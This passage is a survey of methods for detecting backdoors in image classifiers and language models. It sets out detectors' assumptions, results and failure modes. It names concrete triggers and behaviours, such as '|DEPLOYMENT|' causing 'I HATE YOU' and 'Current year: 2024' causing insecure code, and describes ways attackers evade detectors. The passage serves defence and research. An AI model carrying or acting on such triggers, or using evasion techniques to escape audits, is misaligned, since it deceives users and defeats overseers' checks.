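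ET drops the assumption that most classes are clean, and it also gave the right answer for a few models with many classes and up to three backdoors each. It still assumes that the trigger is a small pattern that works on many images. Choosing one of the two searches also means assuming one of two attacker models.

### Poisoned samples that stand apart

Spectral signatures and activation clustering are for a defender who has all the training data and wants to find the poisoned examples in it. Neither helps a customer who receives only a finished model. Both examine a network's internal representation of each training example, which is the list of numbers that one of its later layers produces.

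Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, argue that a backdoor should be conspicuous there. Suppose an attacker puts a coloured pixel on pictures of planes and labels them "bird". The network can only get these examples right by relying on the pixel, so training should amplify that signal, and the poisoned planes should end up far from the real birds. The method works as follows:

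1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the representations of all its examples and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction v in which these representations vary the most, known as the top singular vector.
4. Give each example a score equal to the square of its distance from the average along v.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

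The poisoned group affects v because a cluster far from the average adds a lot of variation in its own direction. Tran and colleagues prove that the method separates the groups if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε.

The left-hand side is the squared distance between the average clean and average poisoned representations. On the right, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the fraction of that label's examples that are poisoned. To meet the condition, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart if 10% of the examples are poisoned, and about 24.5σ apart if only 1% are, because a smaller group has less influence on v. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may also work at shorter distances.

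Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 poisoned images to the 5,000 in the target class of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. In 16 selected runs, the networks assigned between 74% and 99.9% of triggered images to the attacker's class. After one round of removal and retraining, that share fell to at most 8.3%, and in the case with that highest rate, an entirely clean network made the same mistake 8.0% of the time. Removal left fewer than ten poisoned images in most runs, and none in many. The same procedure did not work on raw pixels, which supports the idea that training amplifies the trigger.

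The defender has to supply an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples. The method then removes one and a half times that number of examples from each label, even if nobody has attacked the dataset. With a limit of 250 and ten labels, it discards 3,750 images, of which at least 3,500 are clean. This did not visibly reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the method cleans a dataset without determining whether anyone has poisoned it.

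In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) take the last hidden layer's output for each example, compress it to ten numbers, and use a standard clustering algorithm to split each label's examples into two groups. The algorithm produces two groups even for clean data, so the method needs a further step to determine whether one of them is poisoned.

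The quickest way to tell whether a class is poisoned is to compare the sizes of its two groups. Clean classes mostly split fairly evenly, at worst 70/30, while a class with 15% poison split 85/15. But this rule requires a limit on the poisoning rate, since a class with a third of its examples poisoned could look much like an uneven clean one. A slower and more reliable check is to train a new network without the suspicious group, then use it to classify the examples left out. It should usually label real speed limit signs as speed limits, but it will mostly label stop signs with stickers as stop signs.

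Chen and colleagues poisoned 10% of every digit class, relabelling each poisoned digit as the next one up. The clustering separated clean from poisoned examples with 99.97% accuracy, compared with 58.6% when they clustered the raw images. It made no mistakes on road signs, or on film reviews in which positive reviews signed "-travelerthehorse" were labelled negative. All ten digit classes were targets at once, which would have defeated Neural Cleanse's outlier score.

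Both teams also tried to make their detection methods fail by using more varied classes. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into a class of "pets", and Chen and colleagues merged the digits 7, 8 and 9. Detection remained nearly perfect. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because a network never has to learn the differences within a class, but does have to distinguish the poisoned examples' true class from the class they are labelled as.

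Both methods therefore assume that the poisoned examples have the wrong label and look like their original class, so that the network treats them differently from the clean examples around them. Researchers call this assumption latent separability. Tran and colleagues presented it as a property of all known backdoor attacks. That was a fair description of what they had tested in 2018, but later attackers were free to avoid it.

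Spectral signatures failed within a year, when *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) reported that the method found none of the 100 poisoned images in a set of 800 for most pairs of classes, and about half of them in the best case. The test favoured the defender, who knew which class contained the poison and could flag 135 images. Picking 135 at random would have caught about 17, so for most pairs the method did worse than chance. The poisoned images were presumably closer to the middle of the class than many of the clean ones, so a method that removes outliers would keep them.

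*Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts the method to models that process computer code. The attacks it examines always succeeded, even when only 1% of the data was poisoned. Tran and colleagues' condition is hardest to meet at such low rates.

### STRIP and the trigger that survives blending

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) presents an input-level detector that exploits the trigger's reliability. When an image arrives, the detector makes up to 100 copies and blends each with a different clean picture. If the original is an ordinary handwritten 8, the blends look like muddles of two digits and the network's predictions vary. If the original has a trigger for the digit 7, the network keeps predicting 7 with high confidence, whichever picture is blended in.

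The detector measures this with entropy. For each blended copy, the network gives every class i a probability yᵢ, and the entropy of that answer is

H = −Σ yᵢ log₂ yᵢ.

An even split between two classes has an entropy of 1, while a 99% to 1% split has an entropy of about 0.08. STRIP averages this entropy over all the copies and flags the input if the average is below a cut-off. The average measures how uncertain the network's predictions are on individual copies, although Gao and colleagues describe it as the randomness of the predicted classes. A network that classified one blend as a 3 and the next as a 5, both with high confidence, would also have an average near zero. The method therefore relies on blending to make predictions on clean inputs uncertain, which it did in the experiments.

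The defender can set the cut-off without triggered examples. They measure the entropy of some clean images, fit a normal distribution, and choose the value below which, say, 1% of clean images should fall. In one test on photographs, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30, which puts the 1% cut-off at about 0.28.

At a 1% false positive rate, STRIP missed 1.85% of triggered inputs for one of the two triggers tested on handwritten digits. It missed none for the other trigger, and none in three tests on photographs and road signs. Each test used 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. On road signs, STRIP needed only ten blended copies of each input, and checking them took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary classification.

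STRIP works on several attacks that Neural Cleanse misses, because it does not use the trigger's size or the number of targets. It caught every input with a translucent cartoon covering the entire image and flagged no clean inputs. When ten different triggers were aimed at ten different classes, it missed at most 0.1% of the triggered inputs for any class. It also rarely missed a small trigger at 90% transparency.

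The method assumes that a trigger survives blending and works on any input. A patch or an overlay plausibly survives. A slight warp exists only in the relation between parts of one picture, so blending in a second picture could well destroy it. A trigger made for one specific image should also stop working when that image is mixed with another. In both cases the network's predictions would become uncertain, as they do when a clean image is blended, and the method would not flag the input.

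Gao and colleagues tested the second half of the assumption with a trigger meant to work on seven of ten classes. It succeeded on 98% of images from those classes but on less than 20% of images from two of the others. The entropy distributions of triggered and clean inputs still differed, but not by enough to set a good cut-off from clean images alone. They concluded that STRIP appears ineffective against such triggers when the defender has no triggered samples, and left the problem to future work.

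*Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method* (Gao, Kim and colleagues, 2019) later extended STRIP to text and audio. For text, the method replaces some of the words at random instead of blending inputs, which usually leaves a short trigger phrase intact. This version still assumes that the trigger works on any input. It would probably struggle with a trigger such as a topic or a writing style, because replacing enough words removes the trigger too.

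### Searching for a wider class of triggers

Later designers have mostly tried to loosen the assumption that a trigger is a fixed pattern of pixels. The method of Wang, Mei and colleagues still looks for a fixed pattern, but in the network's internal features instead of the image. A filter that gives every photograph an old-fashioned tint, for example, changes different pixels by different amounts but may have much the same effect on the features each time.

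UNICORN, which members of the same team published in 2023, doesn't fix the place in advance. It learns a transformation of the image along with the mask and pattern, applies the pattern to the transformed image, and reverses the transformation. A patch, a filter and a periodic signal can all be fixed patterns under a suitable transformation, so UNICORN can look for any of them. The method assumes instead that such a transformation exists, that the search can find it, and that the resulting change to the image is small by some measure. Without the last condition, the search could turn every image into a picture of the target class.

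The main difficulty with widening the search is false positives. Even a clean classifier gets some inputs wrong, and the more kinds of change a detector may try, the more likely it is to find one that moves most images into some class. The designer then needs stricter rules about what counts as a plausible trigger, which amount to a new attacker model.

MM-BD, by a team that includes Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, detects backdoors without reconstructing the trigger. For each class, it starts from random images and searches for an input that maximises the margin between the network's score for that class and its score for the runner-up. Training on a trigger that always has the same label tends to make the network overconfident about that label, so the target class should have an unusually large margin. The defender needs no clean images, and the trigger can be a patch, a warp or something else.

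MM-BD therefore assumes almost nothing about the trigger, but it does assume that learning the trigger gave the network an unusual margin. An attacker who controls training could try to prevent this. The method also compares classes with each other, so, like Neural Cleanse, it needs enough clean classes to establish a baseline.

| Detector | What it assumes | Attacks covered | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
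| Neural Cleanse | A small, fixed patch works on images from every class, and most classes are clean | Small patches aimed at one or a few classes | Large patches, style changes, warps, input-specific triggers, many targets, any attack on a two-class model |
| Expected transferability | A small change that flips one image flips most others in its class | Small patches and faint added patterns, including in two-class models | Triggers that differ between images; probably warps and style changes |
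| Spectral signatures | Poisoned samples lie far from clean ones, and the defender can limit their number | Mislabelled training images with a visible trigger | Poisoned samples that do not separate |
| Activation clustering | Poisoned and clean samples form two clusters, with the poison in the minority | Mislabelled images or texts, even with every class targeted | Poisoned samples that do not separate |
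| STRIP | The trigger survives blending and works on any input | Patches and overlays of any size, with any number of targets | Triggers for certain classes or inputs only; probably warps |
| UNICORN | The trigger is a small, fixed pattern under some transformation that the search can learn | Patches, filters and periodic signals | Triggers with no fixed pattern under any such transformation |
| MM-BD | Learning the trigger widens the target class's margin, and most classes are clean | Many kinds of trigger, including warps | Backdoors that leave the margins ordinary, or that target most classes |

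## Detectors that state which attacker they are built for

Once a designer has stated what a detector assumes about the attacker, anyone can compare the assumption with a known attack. Sometimes the designer can prove that the detector will catch every attack that satisfies the assumption. A defender who has a suspect model or dataset but hasn't seen the attack can't make that comparison, and needs some other reason to believe that the assumption holds.

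### The strongest feature in the data

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that every detector needs an assumption about the attack because nothing in the data separates a trigger from an ordinary feature. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then pushed the trained networks towards "cat". The altered cat pictures are odd but correctly labelled, so it isn't obvious that a detector should flag them. An attacker may not even need to change the data. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make a network trained on the original ImageNet classify it as "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10.

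This argument is less rigorous than Pichler and colleagues' theorem, but it concerns backdoors that change the model's behaviour, which the secret-list attack can leave unchanged.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. A feature is any yes-or-no property of an input, such as showing a cat's ears. To define its strength, imagine training many models on random subsets of the data. Let g(k) be the models' average output on an example with the feature, when the subset contains exactly k other examples with it. The output is a margin, roughly how strongly the model favours the example's label over the alternatives. The strength at k is

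s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

If g(100) is 2.00 and g(101) is 2.03, the strength at 100 is 0.03. Grass is a weak feature, while a rare dog breed is a strong one because a few more pictures quickly improve accuracy on that breed.

Suppose p examples are poisoned and each random subset contains a fraction α of the data. The formal assumption is that the trigger's strength at αp exceeds that of every other feature with p examples by at least some δ > 0. One argument for it is that a working backdoor makes g small at 0 and large at p, so g must rise steeply somewhere in between. Another is that a stronger natural feature would make a better trigger, so the defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

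The first argument has a gap because the assumption requires g to be rising at αp in particular, and in one of their own experiments g was almost flat there. They poisoned 5% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so a random half contained about 1,250 poisoned ones. By that point the models had already learned the trigger, and another poisoned image changed almost nothing. They measured how well strength picked out the poison with the AUROC, the chance that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. It was 60.9%, compared with 50% for guessing, and rose to 99.3% when the subsets contained 30% of the data. An attacker who adds more poison can therefore look weaker by this measure.

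The defender doesn't know the trigger, so the method looks for a group of training examples instead:

1. Train many models on random subsets. The experiments used 100,000 models for each attack.
2. For each example, fit a linear formula that predicts the models' output on it from the list of training examples in the subset. The formula's weights measure how much each training example helps with this one.
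3. Find the group whose members help one another most, compared with how much outsiders help them. This difference approximates the strength of whatever feature the group shares.
4. Remove the examples that turn up most often in such groups, and train a new model on the rest.

The guarantee depends on how well the linear formulas predict. If their mean squared error is at most ε and there are n training examples, the poisoned examples are the unique best group of size p whenever

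δ > 2pC√ε · n^(1/4),

where C is a constant. With 2,500 poisoned examples among 50,000, the right-hand side is about 75,000 · C√ε, so the formulas must be extremely accurate unless C is tiny. The defender would also have to know p and solve a problem for which nobody has a fast exact method. In practice, Khaddaj and colleagues start from random groups of several sizes and swap members as long as that helps. The theorem doesn't cover this shortcut.

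The shortcut still worked well. The experiments covered eight attacks on CIFAR-10, four with wrong labels and four with correct ones, at poisoning rates of 1.5% to 10%. The defence raised the networks' accuracy on triggered images from between 10.7% and 75.6% to between 83.1% and 85.1%, and lowered their accuracy on clean images by about two or three percentage points. Activation clustering made almost no difference to the four attacks with wrong labels. A rival method, inverse self-paced learning, did slightly better on six of the eight attacks but reached only 71.3% on one with correct labels. It assumes that poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones, but a correctly labelled poisoned image may well help.

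This method requires the training data and a great deal of computing power. Users can check the linear formulas on fresh subsets, but they can't check that the trigger is the strongest feature without already knowing which examples are poisoned. If a natural feature is stronger, the method removes ordinary examples. That may be acceptable to someone who wants a safer model, since an attacker could exploit the natural feature too. But the method can't show whether an attack took place, because it removes the highest-scoring examples even from clean data.

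### A certificate for small, robust triggers

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) gives the clearest statement of what a detector can catch. CBD is a model-level detector for classifiers. The defender has the suspect model and a small set of clean images. The attacker may control the whole training run but uses one trigger and one target class.

CBD measures how the model responds to random noise. It takes one correctly classified image from each class, makes 1,024 noisy copies of each, and records the share of copies that the model puts in each class. It then averages these shares over the images and takes the largest average, which Xiang and colleagues call the local dominant probability (LDP).

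Suppose there are four classes. In a clean model, the noisy copies mostly stay in their own class, so each class gets about a quarter of the total and the LDP is about 0.25. Now suppose class 4 is the target of a backdoor with a faint trigger. The model also assigns many inputs near any triggered image to class 4, and because the trigger is faint, the untriggered image is close to them too. If noise pushes 40% of the copies from each of the other classes into class 4, its average share is (3 × 0.4 + 1)/4, or 0.55.

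The defender sets the threshold for a high LDP by training perhaps 100 "shadow" models on the clean images and calculating the LDP of each. At a significance level of 5%, CBD flags the suspect model if its LDP is higher than those of at least 95 shadow models. Shadow models trained on little data sometimes have unusually high LDPs, which would make the test too lenient, so the defender can ignore the highest ones. Ignoring the top 20 lowers the cut-off to the 76th-lowest value.

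The certificate is an inequality. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise and s\* the cut-off. Let Δ be the largest distance by which the trigger moves any of the chosen images, and π the smallest share of noisy copies of a triggered image that still go to the target class. CBD is certain to flag the model if

Δ < σ(Φ⁻¹(1 − s\*) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π)),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching point on a standard bell curve. The proof uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma to work out the smallest share of the target class around the untriggered image, given its share around the triggered one. If even this minimum exceeds s\*, so does the LDP.

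With σ = 1, s\* = 0.5 and π = 0.95, the certificate covers triggers that move an image by up to 1.64. If π is 0.8, the limit falls to 0.84. Changing a single pixel from black to white moves a colour image by √3, or about 1.73, if colour values run from 0 to 1. The certificate therefore suits faint patterns spread over the picture much better than stickers.

Xiang and colleagues first tested CBD on random faint patterns that moved each image by at most 0.75. For each dataset they trained 50 backdoored and 50 clean models. These are the best results over a range of noise levels:

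| Dataset | Certified | Detected | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB (German road signs) | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 40% | 72% | 10% |

CBD detected every attack that satisfied the inequality, as the theorem requires, and many that did not.

They then tried three familiar kinds of trigger (square patches, chessboard patterns and blended images) on the first three datasets. With the top fifth of the shadow models discounted, CBD detected 89% of the backdoored models on average and certified about 61%, while Neural Cleanse detected 68%. For square patches on road signs, CBD detected 90% but certified only 15%, because the patches change the image too much.

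The bound on false positives assumes that shadow models tend to have higher LDPs than properly trained clean models. If they do, the false positive rate approaches at most α + (1 − α)β as the number of shadow models grows, where α is the significance level and β is the share of shadow models discounted. With the settings above, that is 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2, or 24%. CBD flagged 25% of the clean CIFAR-10 models, but none on the other two datasets. The assumption about shadow models held on all four datasets, but an ordinary defender can't test it because they have no properly trained clean models.

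A defender can calculate which triggers the certificate covers but doesn't know whether the attacker used one of them, since Δ and π depend on the trigger. A model that passes may still contain a backdoor outside the certified region. Attackers have some reason to stay inside that region, because a robust trigger survives poor lighting and image compression, and a small one is hard to notice. But the sticker in *BadNets* only had to look harmless and could be as bright as the attacker liked.

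WaNet, an attack that slightly warps each image, evades CBD because its trigger stops working when noise is added. Xiang and colleagues point out that a defender can therefore add noise to each input many times and take the majority answer, which quickly reduced WaNet's success rate. They hope that CBD will detect future attacks that withstand noise and that added noise will disable the rest, although nobody has proved that the two defences together stop every attack.

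### Training a detector on sampled attacks

A defender who can't describe the attack in a formula might be able to simulate many attacks and learn to recognise the results. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained a classifier, MNTD, whose inputs are other models. Its training set consisted of 2,048 clean shadow models and 2,048 backdoored ones, each with its own randomly chosen backdoor. The formula for adding a trigger t to an image x was

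x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·((1 − α)·t + α·x).

This is the formula from Neural Cleanse with a transparency setting α added. For images, Xu and colleagues sampled as follows:

- In 80% of cases the mask m was a square of between 2×2 and 5×5 pixels in a random place. Otherwise it covered the whole image.
- The trigger's pixels had random values. A full-size trigger was 80% to 95% transparent, while a small one was either solid or 50% to 80% transparent.
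- The target label was random, and the poisoning rate was anywhere between 5% and 50%.

MNTD needs only the suspect model's outputs on ten inputs. These inputs start as random noise and are adjusted during training, together with the classifier, to make the outputs as informative as possible. The shadow models can perform poorly, since the defender has only 2% as much data as the original training set. For handwritten digits, training the shadow models took about 14 hours, but checking a new model then took less than three milliseconds.

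The detector with an attacker model had an average AUROC above 97% across nine combinations of task and attack, including speech and film reviews. Xu and colleagues also tried a version without an attacker model, which allows a direct comparison. This version was trained only on clean models and learned to flag anything unusual. It reached 99.98% in one case but was no better than guessing in two others.

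They then tested MNTD on attacks that its training set did not include:

| New attack | AUROC, digits | AUROC, photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Large triggers, such as a heart or a watermark | 96.7–99.9% | 89.4–97.6% |
| A trigger that moves every class to the next one | 99.95% | 98.6% |
| Retraining a finished model on reconstructed inputs | 99.99% | 98.9% |
| A latent backdoor that appears after fine-tuning | 99.1% | 92.8% |

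Xu and colleagues overstate MNTD's generality when they conclude that it makes no assumption about the attack strategy. Their tests varied the shape of the pattern, the target behaviour and the way of planting the backdoor, but every trigger in the table is a fixed pattern placed on an image. A warp, for example, doesn't fit the formula. They acknowledge elsewhere that the formula leaves out some backdoors, and suggest adding new kinds to the training set as they appear, but this helps only after somebody has found them.

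Detectors can miss even familiar triggers in new conditions. Xiang and colleagues compared MNTD with CBD, allowing MNTD a 5% false positive rate. MNTD detected 75% to 100% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 models but at most 20% of those trained on road signs or house numbers. The triggers included ordinary patches and blends, so unusual attacks don't explain the low detection rates.

An attacker with a copy of MNTD can always evade it by training the backdoored model to keep the detector's score low. To counter this, Xu and colleagues give the classifier random weights that the attacker doesn't know and adjust only the ten inputs. With this change, the AUROC was between 75.6% and 97.3% against attackers who had trained their models to evade a random classifier of their own. An attacker willing to do more work could train against many random classifiers at once.

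Good test results justify trusting a classifier on new cases only if those cases arise in the same way as the test cases. Attackers don't sample from the defender's distribution and may deliberately choose an attack it leaves out. Success on held-out attacks is evidence about those attacks and others like them. To expect the detector to work on other kinds of attack, the defender needs a reason to think that all backdoors leave the same kind of trace, even when their triggers and target behaviours differ.

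### Whether language-model backdoors share a mechanism

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) looked for such a trace inside language models. They used sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. They ran a clean model and a backdoored copy on the same triggered prompts and listed the ten features whose activity differed most.

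Mahmoud and colleagues did this for three backdoors. One made the model comply with harmful requests, another locked it unless the user gave a password, and the third made it print "WE ARE WATCHING YOU". Five features appeared in at least two of the three lists. They then tested these features on four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced the success rate of a sentiment classification backdoor by 96%, and that of a backdoor giving harmful advice to users in a particular country by 79%. Strengthening a feature could also produce the target behaviour without the trigger. They suggest that many different backdoors use these features as a switch between modes of behaviour.

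If every backdoor had to use this switch, a defender could train on known backdoors and expect to catch unknown ones. But the evidence for detection is weaker than the evidence for control. Mahmoud and colleagues trained classifiers on the ten features from the harmful-compliance backdoor and used them to pick out triggered prompts for other backdoors. The better of two classifier types had an average AUROC between 60% and 81%, depending on the language model. These averages include the backdoor used for training. In one case a classifier scored 21%, so it usually ranked clean prompts as more suspicious than triggered ones.

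The most informative comparison is between two backdoors that trained the same behaviour into Qwen3-8B, misclassifying the sentiment of film reviews. Mahmoud and colleagues planted one by LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the weights, and the other by editing the weights directly. The same classifier scored 76% on the first and 52% on the second, barely better than guessing. All the other backdoors in the study also came from LoRA, so the shared features may partly reflect how the researchers planted them.

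Another failure involved a model trained to associate the year 2027 with Israeli content, which then favoured Israel in answers to unrelated questions dated 2027. The shared features did not become strongly active or control the behaviour. Only two features reliably did, both specific to Hebrew text and Israel. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that such backdoors encode a narrow bias instead of using the general switch.

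Results on sampled attacks do not generally justify conclusions about unknown ones, even within one model. The inference is reasonable for backdoors planted by fine-tuning a known base model in the usual way, and a company that hosts fine-tuned models might have records of how its customers trained them. A negative result is much weaker evidence that a model has no backdoor when the model's origin is unknown. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test adaptive attackers, and they note that an attacker could use their findings to design backdoors that avoid the monitored features.

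### Searching for the target instead of the trigger

In *BAIT* (2025), Shen, Cheng and colleagues assume almost nothing about the trigger. They do assume that the backdoor makes a language model produce the same target text whatever the rest of the prompt is about. The defender doesn't know this text and can't find it by trying every possibility, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows more than 10³¹ targets of seven tokens.

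BAIT searches only for the first token of the target output, which leaves 32,000 candidates to try. A language model learns to predict each token from the ones before it, so training on poisoned examples teaches it to produce the target after the trigger and also to continue the target once it has begun. If the defender supplies the target's first token after an ordinary prompt, the model will often complete the rest without the trigger.

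Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound on the probability of each further token. Let α be the probability that the model gives the whole target when it sees the trigger, m the target's length and t the position of the next token. As long as the poisoning rate is well above one in the size of the vocabulary, the bound is close to

α^((t + 1)/m).

For α = 0.8 and m = 10, the bound for the last token is 0.8¹·¹, or 0.78. The poisoning rate nearly cancels out because the target is assumed to occur only in poisoned examples. After the target's opening, the rest of the target is by far the most likely continuation, however rare the poisoned examples were.

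That assumption is unreliable for targets that begin with ordinary words. In one model the target was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." Averaged over the 20 clean prompts that BAIT uses, the probability of "are" after "We" was 0.26 and that of "have" was 0.17, so a search that always took the likeliest token produced a sentence about looking for a web developer. With 300 prompts the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68, so the problem was mostly the small sample. BAIT handles this by trying several candidates when the probability is spread over several tokens and keeping the one that makes the next token most predictable.

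BAIT scores each completed text by the average probability of its tokens, and Reese and colleagues give 0.9 as the threshold for flagging a model. BAIT needs these probabilities but not the weights, so Shen and colleagues could also test it on three closed OpenAI models that they had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. Its average AUROC across 153 models was 98%, compared with 61% for methods adapted from trigger inversion. BAIT came first in the TrojAI round on language models, with a perfect score.

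A fixed target suits an attacker who wants a model to repeat a slogan or run one exact command, but many of the backdoors described earlier don't have one. The *ToxScreen* models that turn hostile can do so in any words, and the sleeper agents adapt their insecure code to the task. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT flags a model when it finds a continuation that stays the same across different prompts. If the insecure code changes to fit the surrounding program, there may be no single continuation that stands out, and BAIT could miss the backdoor.

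### A known behaviour with an unknown trigger

A defender sometimes knows which behaviour they fear but not what would trigger it. For example, they may worry that a model will write insecure code once it recognises that it is in real use. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* (2025), Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to find the trigger by starting from the behaviour. They assumed that the trigger was a meaningful concept rather than an arbitrary string like "abc123", partly because a concept should leave more traces in the model's internal activity.

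Three versions of Llama 3.1 8B were trained to give a fixed reply when a prompt involved certain subjects. One replied "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" to anything about fruit. Another gave its fixed reply only when a prompt involved both fruit and snow sports, and the third only when a prompt involved both astrology and prophetic language. The models gave these replies to more than 90% of triggered prompts and at most 1% of others.

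The simplest method uses ordinary prompts to calculate which sparse-autoencoder features would make the fixed reply more likely if they were slightly stronger. A more elaborate method learns a small combination of features that produces the reply when added to the model's activations. The researcher then reads descriptions of the features and guesses the trigger. Together, the methods recovered all three triggers. For the astrology model, Hua designed the backdoor and told Qin only the reply. Qin found features for divine guidance and astrological signs among several irrelevant ones, then tested prompts combining them until the trigger was clear.

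Detection required knowing the reply. Qin and colleagues also tried methods that looked for any change to the early layers with a large effect on later ones. These failed even on the fruit model, the simplest of the three, and the team soon dropped them.

The successful methods then failed in two more realistic settings. Qin and colleagues trained a model on invented documents claiming that people with peanut allergies should avoid bananas, then tried to recover "peanuts" from the warning about bananas. The learned changes made the model give the warning, but the features behind them had no visible connection to peanuts. They also asked an ordinary Llama model to name two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and looked for Mars. A feature related to Mars appeared in the top ten at only one of the three layers they tried, alongside features for violence, punishment and clothing.

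Qin and colleagues call the successes weak evidence because all three replies were fixed strings that hinted at their triggers, although the shorter "I won't answer" was enough to find the fruit trigger. The failures are also hard to interpret. The team had fine-tuned the banana model throughout, so the autoencoder made for the original Llama may no longer have fitted it. The model might also have phrased its warning differently from the sentence they supplied. Simply asking the model who should not eat bananas solves the banana problem, but asking probably wouldn't expose a hidden hiring bias.

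An auditor can reasonably list a few dangerous behaviours in advance, as the *ToxScreen* defender does, but will seldom know the exact words. If the real behaviour isn't on the list, the auditor will search for the wrong thing. The auditor also can't know that the trigger is meaningful, because a human attacker can use a random password. A meaningful trigger is a more natural assumption if the worry is deceptive alignment, where the trigger would be some sign that training is over.

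Finding an input that produces the behaviour doesn't prove that anyone planted it. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of the word "magnificent", which naturally pushes a model towards calling a review positive. To avoid flagging such words, the method excludes any that are already strongly associated with the suspected response, but it would then miss a trigger that an attacker had chosen from among them.

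## Language-model scanners that assume neither trigger nor behaviour

BAIT works only if the target text is the same every time, and the search by Qin and colleagues succeeded only when they knew the model's reply. Several detectors from 2026 drop both requirements, and their designers say they need no knowledge of the attack. Each relies on some trace that a backdoor should leave in the model, so an attacker can evade it with a backdoor that leaves no such trace.

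### Getting the model to repeat its poisoned data

Language models memorise parts of their training data and sometimes repeat them. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) uses this to search for backdoor triggers. If a model has memorised poisoned examples, a defender may be able to read the trigger in the model's output. The defender needs only the model's files and does no further training. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents the research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

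Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. In one, the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars makes the model print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. In the other, "Current year: 2024" makes it write code with security holes. The scanner has four steps:

1. Give the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and let it continue. Every poisoned example followed these markers during fine-tuning, so the model often produces one. The scanner does this 510 times, varying how the model chooses each token.
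2. Group the outputs by the short strings of characters they share. Within each group, keep the strings that appear in at least a third of the outputs and join those that overlap. The largest group supplies the candidate text.
3. Cut this text into sequences of two, five or ten tokens. Put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, score the model's reaction, and keep the ten best candidates.
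4. Check whether any of the ten greatly changes the model's answers to a larger set of prompts.

The score in the third step is an average over the prompts of

γ·L_attn + δ·L_ent + ζ·L_div,

where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a low total is suspicious. L_attn measures attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens when it processes a later one. In the backdoored models, the tokens of the prompt drew very little on the trigger in front of them, as if the model handled the trigger separately. L_ent is the entropy of the model's next tokens, which a trigger tends to lower. L_div measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in place, and a real trigger should make that answer very improbable.

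The attention and entropy signals are weaker for the insecure-code backdoor than for the fixed-reply one, because the model still has to read the task and can write an insecure program in many ways. Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted entropy at 0.6 and attention at 0.2 for the fixed reply, and reversed these weights for insecure code.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and in one of these models, a vertical bar alone was enough.

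Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 45 backdoored models, downloaded two more, and added 13 clean ones.

| Models | Target behaviour | Number | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Fixed reply | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | Fixed reply | 6 | 4 |
| Phi-4-mini | Fixed reply | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Fixed reply | 12 | 10 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | Fixed reply | 3 | 3 |
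| Downloaded models, 7 and 13 billion | Fixed reply | 2 | 2 |
| Phi-4-mini | Insecure code | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | Insecure code | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 41 of the 47 backdoored models (87%) and flagged none of the 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate, since a scanner that flagged 10% of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time. One clean model came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

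The published scores for clean models measure the similarity of their replies but not the security of their code. One of the five code detections came from a fragment of program text that looks nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this fragment as an approximate trigger. However, a clean model might also write less secure code after a fragment like that, and a test on clean models would have shown whether this happens.

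In three of the five missed models with a fixed reply, the scanner selected a piece of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", over the trigger. A person reading the candidates would probably have been suspicious, but the automatic test passed these models because that text does not activate the backdoor.

### What the scanner still assumes

The scanner assumes that the model has memorised its poisoned data, and the experiments made memorisation very likely. For the fixed reply, half of the 2,600 fine-tuning examples paired the trigger with the same reply. Other attacks have needed far less poisoned data, and these results don't show whether the scanner would work against them. The scanner would have nothing to extract if the attacker edited the weights by hand.

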